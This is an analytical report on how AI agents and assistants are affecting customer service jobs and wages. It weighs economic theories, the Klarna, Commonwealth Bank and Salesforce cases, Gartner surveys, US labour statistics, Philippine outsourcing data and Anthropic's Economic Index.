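Wages may move in the opposite direction from employment. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as recording transactions, and kept the ones that required judgment. Their employment fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their employment rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

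Autor and Thompson attribute this to a change in who can do the remaining work. When a job loses its easy tasks, fewer people qualify for it, and those who do can ask for higher pay. When it loses its hard tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. The same pattern held across 303 occupations. The researchers rated a task as more expert if its description contained rare words specific to a particular field.

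An AI agent that handles routine contacts should make support workers fewer and better paid, as happened with accounting clerks. An assistant that suggests the diagnosis should make them more numerous and lower paid, as happened with inventory clerks, because beginners could then do work that used to take months of experience. The assistant's effect is probably smaller, because most employers already ask only for a high school diploma and a few weeks of training, so making the job easier would open it to few additional people. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that lose tasks shrink, whatever expertise those tasks require, so an AI agent would reduce employment both by removing tasks and by raising the expertise the job requires.

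The theory depends on Autor and Thompson's assumption that demand for an occupation's output is elastic (ε above 1), which may not hold for customer service. They acknowledge that if demand isn't elastic, the number of accounting clerks could have fallen simply because firms had all the bookkeeping they needed. The number of support workers might fall for the same reason, and then the rise in pay that the theory predicts would not be guaranteed.

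Pay could help tell these explanations apart. If employment and pay both fall, firms probably want fewer support workers, which is displacement. If pay rises while employment falls, the expertise theory looks more plausible, although average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise if the lowest-paid workers lose their jobs.

### When one weak step spoils the rest

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, look at jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole result. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

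Suppose a support worker has to diagnose the problem, choose the right remedy and keep the customer calm, and does each step at a quality of 0.8 out of 1. The quality of the contact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If software takes over the diagnosis, also at 0.8, and the worker uses the time saved to raise the other two steps to 0.9, the contact's quality rises to 0.65. Even if the software diagnosed at only 0.65, the result would be 0.53, still slightly better than before. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining steps the focus mechanism. It makes the remaining human work more valuable, so workers' income can rise even as AI takes over some of their tasks. They conclude that AI exposure scores, which add up the tasks one by one, overstate displacement in jobs like this.

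The Taobao experiment partly fits this idea. Workers with an AI agent got better ratings for their other chats because Alibaba let them keep some of the time the software saved. A company that instead gives workers more chats or cuts staff lowers its costs but improves quality little or not at all.

The mechanism also stops working when software can do every step. If the software reached 0.8 on all three steps, it would match the original service without a worker. Gans notes that workers' pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm then has an alternative to employing them. He also expects AI to displace workers more directly in clerical work than in medicine or law.

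Customer service is especially open to this kind of replacement because its contacts are largely independent of one another. A bad diagnosis spoils the rest of that conversation but doesn't affect the next customer's refund. A company can therefore give some contacts entirely to software and leave the rest to people, which it couldn't do with the steps of a single negotiation. The O-ring argument is strongest for the contacts that stay with people. If companies cut the time workers spend on each of those contacts and neither ratings nor repeat contact got worse, it would be hard to argue that human attention was the bottleneck there.

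## What happened at companies that replaced support staff with AI?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both said that AI had reduced their need for support staff, and both partly backed down in 2025. Both kept using software to handle customer contacts, though critics of automation often cite them as proof that replacement fails. Most of the people who lost work were employed by outsourcing firms, so neither company counted them among its own staff.

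### Klarna's 700 workers

On 27 February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that software built on OpenAI's models had been answering its customers for a month. Klarna calls the software an "AI assistant", but it is an AI agent because it deals with customers itself. It had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time workers. Klarna said that customers were as satisfied with it as with people, got their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries. The company expected the software to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

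The 700 workers were employees of outside suppliers, not Klarna, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna bought customer service from these suppliers. It had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

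So an AI agent that handled two-thirds of the chats replaced less than a quarter of the workers. Some of the other workers may have answered phone calls or email, but the agent also got the easiest questions, and Siemiatkowski later gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as an example. This makes Klarna's comparison with people less impressive, because anyone who gets only short, simple questions will finish faster and hear from fewer customers again. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the agent in 2024, called it "basically a filter" after finding that it recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him on to a person.

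Klarna's forecast of the savings was about right. According to The Information, the company's filing for its stock market listing put them at $39 million for 2024, with the AI agent doing the work of more than 800 people. The Information called Klarna's AI savings "pitifully small", and they are small for a company of its size, but they are larger relative to what it spends on service. Customer service and operations cost Klarna $42 million in the third quarter of 2024, or about $170 million a year if that quarter was typical. Without the AI agent, Klarna would have spent about 23% more on them. The percentage for service alone would be somewhat higher, because the $42 million also covers other operations.

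### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna was also shrinking its own workforce. It stopped hiring in October 2023, and its staff fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year as people left, according to the financial news site Finextra. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Siemiatkowski had promised the remaining employees a share of the productivity gains in their pay. Two months later, he told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that people do.

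In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said that customers should always be able to reach a person and that the company was recruiting again. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that it then had two new support workers, both freelancers in a pilot that Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. People in the pilot choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and told Ivanova it was "very much still AI-first".

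Klarna's pilot mainly threatened the outsourcing firms. One of its goals was to replace the thousands of outsourced workers the company still used, according to the trade publication CX Dive. Klarna's AI agent was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, the same share as in its first month. Mousico's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes the company as saying the pilot was "not a step back from automation".

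In a later podcast interview, which CX Dive summarised, Siemiatkowski said that AI will provide the cheap service that everyone gets, and contact with a person will become a "VIP experience", much as handmade furniture became special once factories made the ordinary kind. He also said, though, that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one. Klarna now recruits some of its support workers from among its own customers, and he said that satisfaction with them was "through the roof".

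By November 2025, Klarna claimed that its AI agent did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, though it is unclear over what period. CX Dive pointed out that customer service and operations still cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Over the same year, Klarna's active users grew by 32 percent and its revenue by 26 percent, so the cost per user fell by about 10 percent. This fits with Klarna's claim but doesn't prove it, because costs per customer often fall as a company grows.

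It is also hard to tell how much the service suffered. Klarna said in early 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the AI agent. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says customers complained about generic answers and about the software's failure with more complicated questions. She calls Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". Both accounts could be right if most customers had simple questions and were happy, while a minority with harder ones had a much worse experience that didn't show up in the average score. Siemiatkowski's admission is probably the best evidence of a real decline, since he had spent more than a year promoting the software, although by then he was also promoting the new human service.

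In May 2025, Klarna said its AI agent was handling two-thirds of inquiries, the latest figure it has given. It is unclear whether that share has changed in 2026, though Siemiatkowski still describes a service in which AI handles the easy questions.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs, and then hundreds

In late July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

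The staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* that the bank reversed its decision on 21 August. The bank told the Australian magazine Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. The bank apologised and let the 45 people choose whether to keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

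The voice bot may have cut calls by 2,000 a week, as the bank said, and the bank may still have needed all 45 people. Its contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day, so the reduction was less than 1 percent, which a busy month could easily cancel out. The 45 jobs were also less than 2 percent of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff, so the reversal is weak evidence of whether AI could replace a larger number.

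The bank was meanwhile rebuilding its chat service with Microsoft. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of contractors who worked on the service had lost their jobs (summarised in Brunskill, *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI*). Many of them worked near Johannesburg for Nutun, a South African outsourcing firm. Current and former employees said AI was doing a growing share of their work while the bank scaled back its contract. One person familiar with the operation said the changes would save the bank tens of millions of dollars a year. The bank responded that it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in the previous six months. Nutun did not comment.

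Johannesburg lost hundreds of jobs and Australia gained 140, so the total probably fell, but the bank has not said by how much. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to AI. If the new Australian staff took over some of the chats that Nutun used to handle, some of the Johannesburg jobs moved to Australia.

People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands* reports that AI was handling nearly nine in ten customer conversations without human intervention. The bank's own claim, as reported by Microsoft, is narrower. It says the bank resolved 84.6 percent of "self-service messaging interactions" within the messaging channel in May 2026. This leaves out phone calls, and perhaps also chats that went to a person from the start. "Within the messaging channel" may only mean that the customer didn't have to phone. Microsoft doesn't explain how the bank decides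 that a problem is resolved, so the figure could be closer to a containment rate than a resolution rate.

The two groups of workers also had different legal protection. People Matters notes that contractors generally fall outside the consultation and redundancy rules in Australia's Fair Work Act. The union could challenge the 45 cuts in a tribunal, but Nutun's staff in South Africa had no similar recourse against the bank.

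### Salesforce, Uber and Microsoft

Salesforce sells business software, including Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. Around the start of September 2025, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in a podcast interview that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were doing much of the work.

Salesforce has since given a different account, in an article about "reshaping, not reducing" its workforce. It says the support team shrank through attrition and redeployment, and that hundreds of employees moved to growing parts of the business. For example, a manager who needed to double the team that checks the AI agents' answers recruited from the support team. The AI agent on Salesforce's help site had 2.6 million conversations in its first year. The company says the agent resolves 63 percent of customers' questions, with about the same satisfaction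 scores as human staff.

The two accounts can both be true, but a few hundred transfers explain only a small part of the 4,000 lost jobs. If 35 percent of support staff left each year, as in the earlier staffing example, and Salesforce replaced none of them, shrinking from 9,000 to 5,000 would take about 20 months, but Benioff made his remark less than a year after the AI agent went live. Salesforce may have started cutting earlier, counted contractors in the 9,000, or moved or dismissed more people than the article suggests. The company benefits from both accounts, because customers who want to reduce their support costs will like Benioff's and those who worry about their employees will prefer the later one.

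Uber cut 10 percent of the team responsible for customer support in July 2026. A spokesperson told UC Today the changes would "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". Uber has not said how many of the jobs were cut because of AI. In an internal memo, the company said it could not expand its use of advanced technology "on top of fragmented processes". This suggests that Uber was reorganising the team to prepare for AI as much as responding to work that AI had already taken over.

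Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, has fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, Information Age reports, citing Bloomberg. This is the largest fall among these companies, though the other companies' figures don't usually include contractors. Without knowing when the decline began or how many customers Microsoft gained, nobody can say how much AI contributed to it.

### What service managers told Gartner

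Gartner surveys heads of customer service departments, which gives a broader view than a handful of famous companies. In autumn 2025, it asked 321 of them and reported that 20 percent had reduced their support staff because of AI. In July and August 2026, it asked 275, and Gibson reports that 21 percent had done so. The share barely changed despite rapid progress in AI over those months. The difference is well within the margin of error, which would be about 5 percentage points either way for a random sample of this size.

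The companies that cut jobs reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. If they were typical in size, this amounts to about 3.5 percent of all support jobs at the surveyed companies (0.21 × 16.7), not counting jobs removed in other ways. At 35 percent annual turnover, a complete hiring freeze would shrink a team by 16.7 percent in a little over six months. Of the managers surveyed, 45 percent reported a freeze, though it may not have been complete or because of AI.

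Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026) reports that in the autumn 2025 survey, 31 percent of managers had made layoffs in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027, while 63 percent were reducing frontline staff gradually through attrition. Gartner had also reported that 55 percent kept staffing stable. The 63 and 55 percent add up to more than 100, so if both figures come from the same 321 managers, at least 18 percent of them gave both answers. Some may have meant that staffing was stable so far but would soon fall, and others may have counted a slow decline as stable.

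Gartner emphasizes redesigning jobs, and 85 percent of the managers said they were giving support workers new tasks and responsibilities. A company can do this while employing fewer support workers, as Salesforce did.

Only 4 percent of managers in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, about a quarter of AI projects of all kinds had delivered the promised return. A manager who expected to save 40 percent and saved 15 would have missed the target without losing money, so these results depend as much on expectations as on the software.

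Managers may not know whether a job cut would have happened without AI, and may prefer to describe it as modernisation. It is also unclear whether they counted workers at outsourcing firms, who accounted for most of the job losses at Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank.

### Gartner's predictions of rehiring

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts would rehire by 2027, though under different job titles. In a survey that summer, 7 percent of managers said their companies had rehired after earlier cuts, and 11 percent said theirs planned to within 18 months. Kathy Ross of Gartner sees this as early support for the forecast.

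If the 7 percent had all cut jobs because of AI, they would be a third of the companies that did so. But Gibson's report of the survey refers only to "previous reductions", which could include cuts made for other reasons. The companies that plan to rehire also may not do so.

The prediction could easily come true without many jobs coming back, because it is about how many companies rehire, not how many people they hire. A company that cuts 500 people and then hires five would count. With its two freelancers, Klarna might have counted in May 2025.

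Gartner (2026) also forecast in October that 30 percent of employees whom companies replaced with AI will be rehired by 2029, often at higher cost, unless employers overhaul their workforce planning. The other 70 percent would not be rehired by then, so the forecast implies considerable displacement even though its headline is about rehiring.

Gartner sells advice to the managers it surveys. Its press release on the first prediction directs clients to a report called *Set a Workforce Reduction Strategy Before Headlines Influence Your C-Suite*. Heads of service departments probably like to hear that companies should be careful about cutting their departments, and a company that expects to cut and rehire needs an adviser more. These incentives don't make the survey results wrong, but they are a reason to give the results more weight than the forecasts. Advisers also disagree with each other.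 Forrester, a competitor, has forecast that job losses could affect up to half of customer service roles in the United States by 2030.

### Blaming AI for ordinary cuts

A company that cuts staff because of weak sales or overhiring can make the decision sound better by crediting AI. Investors may then see the cuts as a sign of efficiency instead of trouble. Leggett wonders how much Klarna's talk of savings had to do with its stock market listing in September 2025.

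AI was not the only reason Klarna's own headcount fell. CX Dive reports that the company shrank from 7,000 employees to 3,000 by using AI. But Siemiatkowski told CBS News in 2024 that Klarna had cut about 800 jobs in 2022 because investors' mood had changed, not because of AI. Klarna says its headcount fell 49 percent between late 2022 and late 2025, which implies that it had just under 6,000 employees in late 2022. So more than 1,000 of the 4,000 jobs had gone by about the time ChatGPT appeared. The 4,000 also don't include the outsourced support workers that the AI agent replaced.

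Moving jobs abroad can also look like automation. The Finance Sector Union said the Commonwealth Bank planned to cut 176 technology and engineering jobs in 2026, and alleged that the bank then advertised some of them through its subsidiary in India. The year before, the union had accused the bank of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation".

Some companies instead have an incentive to play down AI's role in job cuts, because customers and employees dislike hearing that software has replaced people. Siemiatkowski says that people were angry with Klarna after its 2024 announcement. The hotel group Hyatt cut 30 percent of its in-house support staff in the Americas in 2025 and says that this was unrelated to its use of AI. But the head of its AI operation told reporters that lower support costs were "clearly a driver" of its work to automate reservation changes and receipt requests. The cuts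 may have been unrelated to AI, but this automation would make it easier not to refill those jobs later.

### Cuts at somebody else's company

Siemiatkowski says nobody lost their job because of Klarna's AI agent, since the outsourcing firms moved the workers to other clients. He may be right about some of them, but Klarna did not employ these people and was not responsible for what happened to them next. An outsourcing firm can find new work for 700 people when one client leaves, but this gets much harder if its other clients buy the same software.

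A company that outsources its support work can make a large cut and truthfully say it laid no one off. Klarna bought less from its suppliers and the Commonwealth Bank reduced a contract, which saved both companies money and left the suppliers with surplus staff. Reports of the Commonwealth Bank's cuts came from people who worked at Nutun or knew the operation, so similar cuts elsewhere may well have gone unnoticed.

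The whole effect would be visible only if a company published the total hours of human support it pays for, including those worked by its suppliers' staff, and the number of customers it serves. Klarna came closest in 2024, when Siemiatkowski said the number of workers had fallen from 3,000 to a little over 2,000.

### When a reversal is only partial

People also read too much into companies that change their minds. In its article, Salesforce says that Klarna replaced 700 employees with AI in 2023 and hired humans again less than a year later, and argues that companies are reinvesting in their workforces. But Klarna announced the change in 2024, the 700 were not its employees, and the AI agent kept its share of the work. Klarna claimed that the agent was doing the work of more people six months after the supposed reversal than before it.

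In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank fully reversed its decision for the 45 people involved, which showed that it had badly misjudged how many staff it needed. But within a year it was clear that the bank had not given up on replacing support workers.

The reversals support a more limited criticism, that the companies acted too soon. Klarna found that it had made reaching a person too hard for customers, and the Commonwealth Bank cut jobs before it knew whether calls would stay down. Both could have avoided these mistakes by waiting a few months and watching call volumes and the quality of service on harder problems, though waiting would not necessarily have saved the jobs.

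## Are there fewer customer service jobs now?

In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent, according to Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*. In the Philippines, where workers answer calls for many American companies, the call center industry was still growing in late 2026, but more slowly than before.

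### The American count

For its ten-year projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a slightly broader count that includes the self-employed. It projects that customer service jobs will fall 5.3 percent, from 2,666,000 in 2025 to 2,524,100 in 2035, while total employment grows 3.5 percent. Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs, according to the Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. Customer service ranks third mainly because the occupation is so large. Bank tellers and data entry workers are projected to lose a much larger share of their jobs.

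The projected decline is slow compared with the recent one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) gives the previous projection, a loss of 153,700 jobs, or 5.5 percent, over ten years. That implies a fall from about 2.8 million jobs in 2024 to 2.64 million in 2034. But the count was already down to 2.67 million by 2025, so most of the projected ten-year loss happened in the first year.

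The Bureau then projected another slow decline from the lower starting point. That may be right if 2024–25 was an unusually bad year. If jobs instead kept falling by 4.8 percent a year, about 1.6 million would be left in 2035.

### Why a shrinking occupation keeps hiring

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects about 289,500 openings a year for support workers, all of them to replace people who change occupations or stop working. Because it projects that the occupation will lose about 14,200 jobs a year, about 304,000 people, or roughly one in nine, would have to leave each year to create that many openings.

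This is far below the 750,000 replacement hires a year that Dennis Donovan estimates for call centres. The two figures measure different things. When a worker quits one call centre for another, Donovan would count the vacancy, but the Bureau wouldn't, because the worker is still in the same occupation.

Employers could therefore have cut the 130,180 jobs without layoffs, by not refilling about 43 percent of the posts that people left. Payroll data by age can show whether young workers were affected more.

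### Newer figures from call centres

The occupational count stops in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly payroll figures are more recent, but they cover industries, not occupations. The closest industry is "telephone call centers", meaning firms that handle calls for other companies. These firms had 285,600 employees below supervisor level in November 2025, 258,900 in July 2026 and 269,600 in October 2026. The rise since July is probably seasonal rather than a recovery, because call centers take on staff before Christmas and the figures aren't adjusted for the time of year.

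A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics table gives the number of women in the industry and their share of its staff. Those figures imply that total employment fell about 5 percent, from about 325,000 in October 2025 to about 307,000 in September 2026.

So the decline seems to have continued into 2026, at least in this part of the occupation. Business support services, the wider group that includes call centres, employ only 8 percent of American support workers, while retailers employ 15 percent and insurers 12 percent. Median pay for support workers in business support services is $17.68 an hour, nearly $4 below the median for the whole occupation, so these firms may do more of the simple work that is easiest to automate or move abroad.

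### What else could explain the American fall

Offshoring is an obvious possible cause of the American job losses. Call centre workers in the Philippines earn between $243 and $1,948 a month, while Americans average about $2,866, according to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Philippine contact centres increased their staff by 4 percent, or about 65,000 people, to 1.68 million, according to a trade association cited in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Even if all of these people were hired within a year to serve Americans, they would account for only half of the American loss in the year to May 2025. India and other countries may have taken some of the rest.

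AI can also make offshoring easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. The AI assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied made Filipino workers' English sound more native. If a company moves a job to Manila because AI has made the move practical, both AI and offshoring helped cause the loss of the original job.

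The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects less demand for support workers, especially in retail, because websites and mobile apps let customers do simple tasks themselves. These tools came before generative AI, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Bank of America's virtual assistant, Erica, handles about 2 million transactions a day, equivalent to the work of 11,000 employees, according to destinationCRM's *AI Is Causing a Major Shift in Customer Service*. Much of this is showing customers their balance or past transactions, which a banking app could do without AI.

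High interest rates could also have reduced hiring by making it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. In *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*, Forrester doubts that the economy explains the fall, because American job postings for customer service are about 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level while postings overall are above it. It concludes that this is a continuing reduction, not a temporary freeze.

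The overall figures include industries that employ few support workers, which weakens that comparison. Health care and social assistance accounted for about half of the nonsupervisory private-sector jobs the United States added between November 2025 and October 2026. High interest rates could be hurting retailers or insurers while hospitals hire.

The fall could also be a correction after the pandemic. Labour was scarce in 2021 and 2022, and some companies may have hired more people than they needed in the long run. A correction should end near the pre-pandemic level, and customer service postings have fallen well below it. But postings measure hiring, so they can stay low for a while as companies reduce their excess staff.

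Forrester finds that growth in customer service salaries has stagnated since May 2025. Together with falling employment, this suggests that employers want fewer support workers, whether because of AI, offshoring or a weak economy.

The explanations predict different things, so better data could help separate them:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI | Customers contact companies as often as before, but people handle fewer of the contacts. Jobs fall most at companies that adopted AI agents. |
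| Offshoring | People still handle the contacts, and the hours worked abroad for American customers rise. |
| Self-service | Customers contact companies less often. The decline began before 2022. |
| Interest rates | Jobs fall most in industries that depend on borrowing, and return when rates fall. |
| Post-pandemic correction | Jobs fall most where companies hired most in 2021 and 2022, then level off. |

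The most useful figure would be the number of customer contacts that people handle, including outsourced workers abroad, but companies rarely publish it. The timing of the fall in jobs is consistent with AI playing a part, but nobody can say how large a part without that figure.

### Did AI create jobs in the Philippines?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is increasing demand for call centre workers. He cites figures from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), reported by Rogelberg, in which employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to 2 million. "This is Jevons paradox in action," Slok wrote, meaning that cheaper calls lead companies to buy more of them.

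The figures show that AI had not shrunk the Philippine industry by 2025, contrary to predictions of a rapid collapse. They don't show that AI caused the growth, most of which happened before companies had generative AI. Companies already had a good reason to hire in Manila in 2016, because wages there were low.

If AI had become the main cause of growth, growth should have sped up once companies adopted it. Nearly doubling in nine years means average growth of 7 or 8 percent a year, while contact centres have recently grown by 4 percent a year. The two figures cover different groups, and large industries often grow more slowly as they mature, but neither point supports Slok's argument.

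The 2 million figure also seems to include more than call centres. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that about 1.9 million people worked in the whole industry in 2025, including in information technology and business processes such as back-office work. Demand for programmers or accountants could therefore have raised the total even if call centres had stopped growing.

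In August 2026, Slok (2026) also argued in *Where Is the AI Jobs Shock* that if AI were replacing office workers at scale, the Philippines and India should be affected first. The national unemployment rate was near 5 percent in the Philippines and near 6 percent in India, both well below their 2021 levels.

But 2021 was a pandemic year, so almost any later year would look better. The national unemployment rate also barely reflects changes in a single industry. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 4 percent of a labour force of roughly 50 million. If it lost a tenth of its jobs and none of those workers found other work, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. The effect would be even harder to see in India because the labour force is much larger. Slok gives no headcount for Indian call centres, so his case for India depends entirely on the unemployment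 rate.

### Philippine growth in 2026

The Philippine outsourcing industry kept growing in 2026, but its revenue grew faster than its workforce. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported in July that export revenue was still rising while employment growth slowed. That month, IBPAP lowered its 2028 forecasts for revenue and jobs (菲律賓商报, 2026, *IBPAP經路線圖評估後下調 2028年IT-BPM行業營收及就業預測*). It now expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028, up from $40 billion in 2025 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*).

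In September, IBPAP's outgoing head, Jack Madrid, said the group had shifted its strategy from adding jobs to developing skills for AI and more valuable work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). In November, The Straits Times reported that employment was still rising but that the challenge was to create more entry-level jobs.

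This is roughly what would happen if demand were growing only slightly faster than output per worker. Slower growth could also have other causes, such as competition from other countries.

Most of these figures come from trade associations, which have reasons to reassure clients and workers. They are also totals, which can hide losses at individual firms. The contractors near Johannesburg lost their work while the Philippine total was still growing, and similar losses in Manila could be offset in the total by new contracts elsewhere.

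A 2025 working paper from the International Monetary Fund found that outsourcing, especially call centres, has the highest share of Philippine jobs at risk of displacement. The Manila Times (2026) reports that the most exposed workers are women in well-paid service jobs. These are measures of AI exposure, so they don't contradict the growth in employment, but they suggest who would be affected if employment fell.

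### How the forecasts compare

Forrester expects a much larger fall than the Bureau of Labor Statistics does. Forrester's *AI Reshapes Customer Services Jobs* (2026) says that 49 percent of current customer service jobs "will be lost to AI" by 2030. Bloomberg reported the forecast more cautiously in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun*. The article says it is impossible to determine future job losses, and in it Forrester's Kate Leggett estimates that almost half of customer service roles will be "affected" by 2030. An affected job may still exist with different tasks.

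The next table converts the forecasts into average yearly changes, treating Forrester's 49 percent as a net loss over four years.

| Forecast or count | Total change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection, 2025–35 | −5.3% | −0.5% |
| Official count, May 2024 to May 2025 | −4.8% | −4.8% |
| Ashish Nagar of Level AI, over five to ten years | −10% to −30% | −1% to −7% |
| Forrester, by 2030 | −49% | About −15% |

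The latest official count falls within Nagar's range. The recent decline would have to slow sharply to match the Bureau's projection, or become about three times as fast to match Forrester's forecast.

Forrester's forecast would also require companies to change how they cut jobs. If it applied to the United States, employers would have to cut about 1.3 million jobs in four years, or more than 325,000 a year. Only about 304,000 people leave the occupation each year, and that number would shrink along with the workforce, so employers would have to lay people off even if they all stopped hiring. Gartner's surveys don't show cuts on anything close to this scale, since only about a fifth of service managers had cut staff because of AI.

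The net loss would be smaller if companies created new jobs supervising the software, as Forrester expects. Forrester also warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place", and that many contact centres won't reach the projected rates of automation because mistakes are too expensive or their systems don't connect. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* forecasts that the American economy as a whole will lose 10.4 million jobs, or about 6 percent, to AI by 2030.

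The official projection may underestimate how quickly jobs will be lost. The Bureau expects automated systems to take over more tasks gradually, and some companies to stand out from competitors by keeping their own service centres for complex inquiries. Both assumptions are reasonable, but most of the loss that the Bureau's previous projection spread over ten years happened in one. If the count fell another 4 or 5 percent in May 2026, the occupation would already be close to the level that the Bureau now projects for 2035.

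## In other office work, does AI do the job or help with it?

Outside customer service, office workers hand some tasks over to AI and work through others with it, in roughly equal shares. In experiments, working with AI usually makes them faster. When AI does a professional's work alone, results vary widely. In one test, experts found its work at least as good as the professional's about three-quarters of the time, while in another it never met the employer's standard.

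### Handing over a task or working on it together

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports, the Anthropic Economic Index, on how people use its AI model Claude. An automatic classifier matches each conversation in a large sample with a task from the US government's descriptions of occupations, and sorts the conversations by how the person worked with Claude.

In its March release, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with Claude into five types, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a whole task, such as translating a document, and takes the result. In a "feedback loop", which is also automation, the user sends the result back for changes, such as making an email more casual. In the three augmentation types, the user develops a piece of work with Claude over several turns, asks it to check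 something they have done, or uses it to learn. A manager who tells Claude to write a report is therefore automating, while one who writes the report and asks Claude for criticism is augmenting.

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) based the first release on more than four million conversations on Claude's website, and classed 57 percent as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. By August 2025, automation was slightly ahead, at 49 percent to 47. In November, automation fell to 45 percent and augmentation rose to 52, which Anthropic attributed partly to product changes. Augmentation reached 53 percent in February 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. That is the latest overall share, because the newest release, from June 2026, concentrates on other measures.

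Companies hand over much more of their work to Claude than people using its website do. They often connect their own software to Claude through its API, so a program sends the requests. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 percent of this business use was automation, compared with about half of use on the website. Companies commonly use the API for customer service, including automated help with payments and bills.

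Automation then "decreased sharply" in the API data between November 2025 and February 2026, but that doesn't mean companies went back to doing the work themselves. PPC Land attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows. By February, much of the traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which breaks one job into many small requests that the index labels as separate tasks.

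### What the sorting misses

The index records what people ask for but not what they do with the answer. If a consultant requests a full market report and then rewrites most of it, the conversation counts as automation. When a manager spends an hour refining a report with Claude, that counts as augmentation, even if the company no longer needs the junior analyst who used to write it. Economists have used this split to look for job losses, but the labels describe only the person in the conversation, not coworkers whose jobs may be affected.

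The labels also depend on which product people choose. In its June release, Anthropic (2026) found that people who got a blog post or article from Claude typically went through 13 rounds with it in a chat, but wrote a single prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats. About two-thirds of this gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A gap of 0.26 points remained when both products used the same model, so better models don't fully explain the difference. The split on the website could therefore stay near half and half while people hand over more of their work elsewhere.

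Many of the conversations are also unrelated to a job. In February 2026, 42 percent were personal and 12 percent were coursework. Programming and related tasks made up 35 percent, far more than their share of office work.

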